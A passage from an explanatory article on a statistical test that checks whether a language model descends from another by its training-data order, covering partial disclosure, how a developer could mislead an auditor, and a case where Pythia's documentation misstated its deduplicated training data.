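Other developers may be unwilling to publish their data because of copyright claims or competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a compromise for their test, in which a developer reveals only part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. This partial disclosure would let outsiders check claims about a model's descent without seeing the rest of the data, but it wouldn't help them find a narrow dataset that the developer had left out of the disclosure.

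A developer could also mislead an auditor by supplying a checkpoint that had already undergone the finetuning in question. An independence test would correctly show that the two models are related, but comparing them would reveal nothing suspicious.

Documentation can be wrong by accident too. Pythia's developers say that one of their models, which researchers often use to study training, was trained on a deduplicated version of the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested it and found strong evidence ($p=10^{-60}$) that it had been trained on the version with duplicates. They could discover this only because the developers had published the order of both datasets.
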